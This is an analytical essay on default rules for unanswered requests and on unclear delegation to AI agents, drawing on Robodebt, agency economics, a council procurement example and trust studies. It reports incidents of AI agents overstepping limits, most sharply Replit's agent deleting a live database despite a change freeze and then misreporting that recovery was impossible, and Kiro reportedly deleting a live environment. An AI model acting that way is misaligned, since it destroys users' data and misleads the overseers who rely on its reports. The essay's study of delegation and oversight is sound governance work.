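Article 13(4) of the European Union's Services Directive (*Directive 2006/123/EC*, 2006) treats a business's application for a permit to offer a service as approved if the authority doesn't respond in time.

Several conditions make this fairer. The authority must set a reasonable period and publish it in advance, and the period starts only when the applicant has submitted all the documents. If the case is complex, the authority may extend the period once, for a limited time, but it must give its reasons and tell the applicant before the original period ends. It must also acknowledge the application and tell the applicant if silence will mean yes.

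Countries can make arrangements other than tacit approval if an overriding public interest justifies them, including the legitimate interests of third parties. This exception matters because Article 9 of the same law lets a country require a permit only if a less restrictive measure wouldn't work, in particular because an inspection afterwards would come too late to be effective. Tacit approval can therefore skip a check that the country required because a later one would come too late.

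### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on silence, but it counted ordinary people's silence against them. Robodebt was an automated scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, not an AI agent. The Department of Human Services compared the income people had reported with figures from the tax office. If the two didn't match, the system prompted the person to explain the difference online.

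If the person didn't respond or couldn't explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the fortnights in the period. Wherever this average was higher than the income the person could have without losing benefit, the system assumed an overpayment and raised a debt. This account comes from the official inquiry's 2023 report, as excerpted by the campaign group Self Employed Australia in *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

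Suppose a woman earns 13,000 in six months, loses her job and claims benefits for the next six. If her employer's record covers the whole year, averaging spreads her earnings over 26 fortnights at 500 each, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She then appears to have hidden income the whole time she was on benefits.

*Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017) reports that people at first had 21 days to respond to the initial letter, and later 28 days from receiving it. Glenn, then Australia's acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, described one woman who was overseas when her letters went to her parents' address, where she hadn't lived for years. Her debt fell from A$1,441.64 to A$267.51 after an officer reassessed it. Another woman didn't respond to the first letter and received a bill for A$5,874.53, which was later reduced to zero. The system had assumed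 she worked for a firm all year, although the department's records showed that she had left in November.

These people had complained, so their cases may be worse than average. But in excerpts that Self Employed Australia reproduces, the inquiry concluded from the scheme's pilot that 60% of the planned reviews could be expected to produce debts that were probably inaccurate, because they relied on averaging. Unanswered requests clearly differed from answered ones here, because the average was most misleading for people with irregular work, who could also have trouble finding payslips from five years earlier.

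Glenn concluded in 2017 that the debts were accurate given the information the department had, but that conclusion has not held up. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the Solicitor-General advised in 2019 that aspects of the averaging broke social security law. The commission found that an official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during the 2017 investigation. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people.

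The Robodebt system applied a default approved by people in government who had no legal power to set it. An agent should therefore apply a default only if the person who chose it was entitled to. The default also used silence to settle a question of fact, which was how much someone had earned in a particular fortnight. Silence can be a reason to close a file, but it is poor evidence of income.

Under both the Services Directive and Robodebt, the party that doesn't respond loses. The directive applies this rule to an authority that has a complete application, a duty to answer and a time limit it published itself, whereas Robodebt could apply it to someone who had never seen the letter. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear path to review, and that departments explain in plain language how the process works.

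### When an agent's request goes unanswered

Claude Code's auto mode stops if it gets no answer. Under Yan's proposed countdown, the agent would go ahead without an answer if the user can undo the action.

Stopping is usually the safer choice, but it isn't always harmless. An agent that stops halfway through moving the council's records to a new system may leave them split between the two. It is better for an agent to ask before starting such a job, and to have instructions for returning everything to a safe state if a later request gets no answer.

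### A rule for the council's contract

Someone with authority to commit the council should set the dates when they approve the criteria for bids. The officer's two weeks should start only when she has the complete file and has confirmed receiving it. Otherwise the agent could leave her almost no time by sending the file late.

The agent may ask for more time but shouldn't grant it. If it gave one slow bidder an extra week, it would influence who competes. The officer can extend the bid deadline once, for all bidders, if she does so before it passes and states a reason. She can also approve an exception in advance, such as an extra day for all bidders if the council's website fails on the last afternoon.

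The agent should never sign the new contract just because no one has replied by the deadline. The council still needs software on 1 April, so it should agree with the current supplier beforehand that the old contract can run for one more month at the same price, about 4,200. That extension binds the council too, so a person with authority has to approve it in advance.

| Date | What the agent does if it has no decision |
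|---|---|
| 1 March | Sends the complete file and asks the officer to confirm that she has it |
| 3 March | Phones her office if she hasn't confirmed |
| 8 March | Reminds her |
| 15 March | Sends the file to a named deputy with the same authority |
| 22 March | Asks the finance director |
| 29 March | Extends the old contract by one month and tells all three |

If the officer doesn't confirm receipt by 3 March and nobody at her office can reach her, the agent should go to the deputy at once rather than wait until the 15th. If all three stay silent, nobody has chosen a supplier. The agent shouldn't treat their silence about the extension as permission to do anything more, because silence after an act is also weak evidence of approval.

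### Blocking a decision by ignoring it

Refusing by default lets people block things without taking responsibility. A manager who dislikes a proposal can leave it unanswered and never has to give a reason that somebody could challenge. The Services Directive deals with this by counting silence as approval and requiring any refusal to give full reasons and be open to appeal.

That solution suits a business waiting for a permit, because the business has a right to an answer and may lose income without one. It doesn't suit the council's contract, since a bidder has no right to win just because an officer is slow, and the agent loses nothing by waiting.

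The council can also deal with neglect by referring an unanswered request to someone else instead of treating silence as a final refusal. In the timetable above, an officer who ignores the file for two weeks loses the decision to her deputy. The agent can also give her manager a monthly list of the requests she left unanswered. She can still refuse a request, but she has to do so explicitly. This takes up more people's time, so for small purchases the council might do better to let the agent buy without asking, up to a spending limit.

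In some cases doing nothing is clearly more dangerous than acting. If the agent finds that someone has stolen a password to the council's payment system, it shouldn't wait three weeks for permission to lock the account. The council can decide in advance that the agent may lock it if nobody answers within ten minutes, because a person can unlock it later. Changing the bank details or paying a ransom would still need a person's decision.

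## How unclear delegation creates shadow authority and affects trust

The council's timetable names the officer, her deputy and the finance director, so the agent always knows whom to ask. Many organizations never write such a list. Their agents keep working anyway, and over time an agent may gain shadow authority, meaning that it settles questions in practice although nobody entitled to delegate them has done so.

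### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A boss with formal authority can always overrule a subordinate. But if the subordinate knows much more and their aims are fairly close, the boss does better to accept the subordinate's proposal.

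In their model, a principal and an agent choose among projects that look alike until somebody investigates them. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E and otherwise learns nothing. The agent does the same with probability e. An informed principal picks her own favourite. An uninformed principal accepts the proposal of an informed agent. The agent therefore gets its way with probability:

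Real authority = (1 − E) × e

Suppose the council's officer studies half the files closely enough to form her own view, and the agent is well informed 90% of the time. The agent's real authority is then (1 − 0.5) × 0.9 = 0.45. If she takes on more work and studies only 10% of the files that closely, its real authority rises to (1 − 0.1) × 0.9 = 0.81. Nobody has granted the agent more formal authority, and the officer can still refuse any proposal.

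How much the council loses depends on how well the agent's proposals suit it. If the agent's favourite is worth a share α of the best project on average, the council can expect a share E + (1 − E)eα of the best possible value, before counting the officer's time:

| Value of the agent's favourite to the council (α) | Officer informed half the time | Officer informed a tenth of the time |
|---|---|---|
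| 90% of the best | 90.5% | 82.9% |
| 60% of the best | 77.0% | 58.6% |
| 30% of the best | 63.5% | 34.3% |

A busy officer who delegates to a well-matched agent gives up fairly little and saves a lot of time. Aghion and Tirole even find that, in a sense, the best organizations always have overloaded bosses. It can therefore be sensible for an agent to hold real authority, which becomes shadow authority only when nobody entitled to grant it has chosen to do so.

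The formula depends on strong assumptions. It assumes that people learn either all of the truth or none of it, when they usually learn part of it. It also assumes that an uninformed principal prefers the agent's proposal to doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some proposals could seriously harm her, she could use her formal authority to demand evidence that the agent's proposal isn't one of them.

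Keeping e fixed is also a simplification. In the full model, employees put more effort into proposals when the boss interferes less, so e rises as E falls. If e equaled 1 − E, for example, the officer's inattention would raise the agent's real authority from 0.25 to 0.81. A fixed e probably suits software better than employees, since a program doesn't research suppliers harder when the officer stops reading.

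*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the same distinction to AI that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs. Such a system can gain real authority even if managers keep the final sign-off, much like the agent that offered the council a single package.

### How shadow authority forms

Overload and urgency both lower E without anyone deciding to lower it. An agent's power can also grow because its mandate or access grows.

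An agent can gain shadow authority through a series of small extensions to its task. It might start by listing unpaid invoices, then draft reminders, then send them, and finally offer debtors payment plans. Whoever allows the payment plans may see them as a small step from sending reminders, although the original job was only to list the invoices.

*Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (Bosch, Kazman and colleagues, 2026) reports a consultant's account of engineers who gave an underwater vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. In a later test, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. The engineers chose to extend its autonomy, so this is a case of authority growing faster than testing, and not quite one of authority growing unnoticed.

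A technical setting can also start to work as policy when people treat whatever the software accepts as allowed. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems*, by Bucci, Caballero and Karp, describes a draft standard that an AI agent and a person wrote together for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet. They submitted it through an open channel on GitHub, a site for sharing code, without the working group's authorization. An automatic Slack notification revealed the submission. The records listed a valid contributor, but no step in the process checked whether the group wanted the draft.

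Shared responsibility can have a similar effect. Aghion and Tirole point out that a boss gains less from stepping in when several bosses share the benefit. Suppose one reviewer would study half the files, but three reviewers each study only a tenth because they expect the others to do it. If they choose files independently, the chance that at least one has studied a given file is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The agent's real authority rises from 0.45 with one reviewer to about 0.66 with three. Support for this effect comes more from theory and ordinary experience of committees than from documented incidents with AI agents.

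Agents can also inherit access from a person. A coding agent that runs under an engineer's account can usually do whatever the account allows, including things the engineer would never do without asking a colleague.

### The AWS outage

In December 2025, a service at AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, failed after an engineer used Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* cites a Financial Times report, based on accounts from Amazon employees, that Kiro had decided to delete and re-create the environment it was working in. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the outage lasted 13 hours, and Amazon's AI tools reportedly had an operator's permissions with no mandatory review by a second engineer.

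Amazon disputes much of this. It blames a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account) and argues that the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. It also calls the report of a second incident at AWS entirely false. GeekWire reported that the company acknowledged a limited disruption to one service in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro requests authorization by default before it acts.

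Amazon's defence is fairly good evidence of unclear delegation. If the permissions were broader than expected, the account allowed more than somebody at Amazon had intended, whether one blames the engineer or the software. Amazon's statements leave open whether the engineer approved the deletion or had changed Kiro's default setting. Even if the engineer approved it, they may have had no more right to make that decision than Kiro did.

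Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* adds that Amazon's leadership wanted 80% weekly use of the tool. Such a target could push staff to delegate work to the tool before anyone has set limits on what it may do, although there is no evidence that this happened here.

### Five ways for delegated authority to fail

Bucci, Caballero and Karp wrote their threat model for the Decentralized Identity Foundation. It is still an editor's draft, and it sorts failures into five kinds without measuring how common each one is. Applied to the council's contract, they look like this:

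| Authority is not properly | What goes wrong | Example at the council |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | The grant is wider or lasts longer than the job requires | The agent keeps access to the signature account after the renewal |
| Attested | No record connects the act to the person who authorized it | The contract is signed, but nobody can show who approved it |
| Enforced | A limit exists, but nothing checks it when the agent acts | A policy forbids the agent to sign, and the software lets it |
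| Authenticated | The system mistakes who is acting, or treats a login as proof of continuing authority | A former officer's account can still approve contracts |
| Interpreted | The instruction is valid, but the act isn't what the person meant | The agent reads "best value" as "lowest price" and drops the secure bid |

All five problems get worse with time. A system may check an agent's authority when it issues a credential and never check again, so the agent can keep acting after the job is finished or the reason for it no longer applies. Bucci and colleagues call this "ghost execution".

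The draft also proposes that systems check whether the person behind a grant of authority can still change or withdraw it. If the council's officer falls seriously ill, she can't tell the agent that her priorities have changed, and it may keep following her last instruction for weeks. The draft lists five states for such a person: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive and permanently incapacitated. Each has its own rule about who may direct the agent. The draft leaves open who would judge which state someone is in, which seems a large gap because that judgment could take control away from the person.

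Unclear delegation mostly comes from failures to set limits or to interpret them correctly. Poor records can also contribute, because they let each team assume that another team gave approval. Enforcement failures can happen even when everyone understood the limit.

### Clear limits and broad mandates

An incident at Replit, a company that sells coding tools, was of that last kind. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with Replit's agent. He had declared a freeze on changes and told the agent to do nothing more without his permission. By his account, it deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live databases.

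The agent had the technical permission to delete the database and used it against Lemkin's instruction. He could hardly have made the limit clearer, so a better-written grant of authority wouldn't have helped. Separating the databases was a better remedy because it took the permission away.

Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, put one in charge of a real shop in San Francisco in 2026 with the aim of making a profit. The agent had far more power than most, including over what to sell, but this wasn't shadow authority because the owner gave it that power on purpose. Even so, a broad mandate can leave a particular act unclear. An instruction to run the shop at a profit doesn't settle whether the agent may promise someone a job for two years.

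Of the three cases, only the AWS outage is good evidence of unclear delegation, though the two sides dispute what the agent did.

Outsiders may have a claim whichever kind of failure occurred. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees, over a discount its chatbot had promised.

The tribunal based its decision on negligent misrepresentation. It found that the airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that the customer had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The tribunal didn't have to find that the chatbot had authority to offer a discount. The decision doesn't bind other courts, but it suggests that an organization can't escape a claim by showing that it never decided what its software was allowed to say.

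### Measured trust

It is hard to show that unclear delegation erodes trust. A direct test would give some people an agent with clear limits and others one with vague limits, have both agents do the same thing, and then measure trust. Existing studies measure something close to this at best.

Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, had 20 computer-science students do five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated it from 1 to 5:

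| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 3.90 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.70 |
| Compare internship offers | 3.95 | 2.50 | 4.70 |
| Plan a schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 4.30 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 3.80 | 2.40 | 4.80 |

All 20 students objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them. Pochampally and colleagues say people feel "delegation regret" when they are satisfied with an agent's work but regret that it acted without their approval.

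But the agent's task was to draft and send the email. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should have reviewed it first. In agency law terms, the agent probably had express authority. The students seem to have regretted giving the agent so much authority. That finding is useful to designers, but it doesn't measure trust after an agent oversteps its authority.

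The students also rated the email as the least successful task, so its quality may explain part of the low trust. No group used an agent that showed the draft before sending it, so it's unclear how much a preview would have helped.

The agent came closer to actually overstepping on the schedule task, where it saved a file that 8 of the 20 students said they hadn't expected. Average trust on that task was still 3.85, about the same as on the tasks where the agent only gave advice. The distrust over the email doesn't seem to have spread to the other tasks either, which suggests the students judged each kind of action separately instead of forming one opinion of the agent.

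In *Babysitting AI Agents*, a larger study of willingness to delegate, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) used a language model to search 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about how agents had carried out delegated work. They found 6,623 complaints in 4,367 posts. About 14% involved overstepping, such as working outside the task or taking a consequential step without asking. Users do complain about oversteps, but these figures don't show how common oversteps are, because people choose what to post.

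They then surveyed 73 experienced agent users. Each read scenarios about five kinds of failure and rated how serious each failure was, how easy it would be to notice, and how likely they would be to delegate again. Respondents said they would be least likely to delegate again after an agent got around a security control, rating the likelihood at 2.14 out of 5.

In the survey, people who had experienced a failure were about 0.87 points more willing to delegate than people who only thought one plausible. This counts against the claim that oversteps destroy trust, but doesn't refute it. The survey recruited people who use agents often, so it probably missed those who had given up on them after a bad experience. It also covered many failures besides overstepping, and relied on what people said they would do.

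Participants rated the more severe kinds of failure as harder to notice. Trust may therefore stay high after an agent oversteps its authority because nobody saw it happen. If a council surveys its staff and finds that they trust the agent, the council has learned little about whether the agent stays within its authority.

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in fields such as defence, banking, government and software services in March and April 2026. Their evidence is often closer to assertion than measurement. One respondent, at a national digital agency, said that about 94% of staff used generative AI every day while internal policies were still being developed.

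Bosch and colleagues hypothesize that an AI system is less trustworthy when its authority exceeds its testing, containment and human oversight, and that it causes needless friction when its authority falls short of them. A respondent at a bank described strict human review as friction that the bank accepted to reduce risk. The study didn't measure users' trust or how often systems overstepped their authority, and its sample was chosen for variety, so it can't show how common either mismatch is.

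In *When Robots Say No* (2025), trust in a robot rose until the robot broke it, then fell and gradually recovered. An explanation from the robot seemed to help. But *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites experiments by Esterwood and Robert in which apologies, denials, explanations and promises all failed to restore trust fully after three violations. These results may not apply to agents that exceed their authority, because a robot can let a teammate down without doing so.

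People can also lose trust in the person working with the AI. In *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026), participants judged a technician who either succeeded or failed. Among the 219 who saw the technician work with AI, failure lowered trust in the technician but had no significant effect on trust in the AI. The study didn't test whether the two effects differed, and it concerned errors rather than oversteps. Still, an officer whose agent exceeds its authority might reasonably worry about her own reputation.

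### When losing trust is reasonable

Even if oversteps do lower trust, the loss may be an improvement. Suppose a user thinks there is a 90% chance that an agent is careful and oversteps in 2% of jobs, and a 10% chance that it is careless and oversteps in 20%. After seeing one overstep, the user should put the chance that it is careful at only 47%:

(0.9 × 0.02) / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2) = 0.47

The agent would then have to complete 12 jobs in a row without overstepping to bring the figure back to 90%. So the evidence can justify a sharp fall in trust followed by a slow recovery. Since agents in AuthorizationBench overstepped in about a fifth of runs, some users probably trust their agents too much to begin with.

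Unclear delegation should shift some of the user's distrust from the agent to the organization that deployed it. The Replit agent ignored a plain instruction, which is a good reason to distrust it. If nobody had set a limit, the same act would be weaker evidence against the agent and stronger evidence against the organization. Replacing the model would then do little good, because the new one would have the same vague mandate.

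### Remedies

The usual remedies are a named owner, a register of delegated decisions, and regular expiry and review. The owner should be one person who is entitled to make the decision and answers for it. In the earlier example, one reviewer who reads half the files leaves the agent with less real authority than three who each read a tenth. Naming an owner helps only if that person has time to read the files.

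A register lists what the agent may decide, who gave it that authority and when it ends. For the contract renewal, it could be very short:

| Decision | Owner | What the agent may do | The grant ends when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking bidders for missing pages | Procurement officer | Send routine requests | Bidding closes |
| Dropping bids over the price limit | Procurement officer | Drop them and report each one | The officer receives the shortlist |
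| Extending the old contract | Finance director | Extend it once, by a month, at the same price | Somebody signs a new contract, or on 30 April |
| Signing the new contract | Finance director | Prepare a draft only | No grant exists |

The register should describe the powers the agent uses in practice as well as those someone meant to give it. If staff discover that the agent has been rejecting late bids for months, the owner can either approve the practice from now on or stop it.

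Expiry keeps old permissions from piling up. An agent that gains two permissions a month and never loses any has 24 after a year. If each permission lapses after three months unless its owner renews it, the agent has at most 6 that nobody has reviewed since they were granted. If the owner renews everything automatically, the agent still has 24. Bucci and colleagues also stress that a grant should end when its reason ends, even if that is before its expiry date, so the register lists the event that ends each grant wherever possible.

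A review should not rely only on people's memories, but should go through actual records or a list of typical oversteps. When Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 people, only 36 could describe a specific delegation failure unprompted, although participants recognized many more once they read concrete examples.

A council could also estimate E by occasionally planting a faulty proposal and checking whether the approver objects, as long as someone can withdraw it before it takes effect. Anthropic's planted commands worked this way, and the testers' refusal rate would put E at roughly 0.14, although some people may have refused or approved for other reasons.

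There is little evidence that any of this works. After the outage, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, but its statement includes no results. When Mittal and colleagues asked people how they would respond to a failure, those thinking about oversteps tended to suggest changing the agent's permissions. People who had experienced a failure leaned more towards better instructions and manual checks. These answers reflect what users find practical, and the Replit case shows that an agent may not follow a clear instruction.

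An organization could test the remedies fairly cheaply by introducing the register in half its departments first. It would count unauthorized actions by agents in both halves, using records the agents can't edit, and measure how much staff time the register takes. Counting only reported oversteps would be misleading, because a department that has just learned what its agents may do will probably report more oversteps at first.
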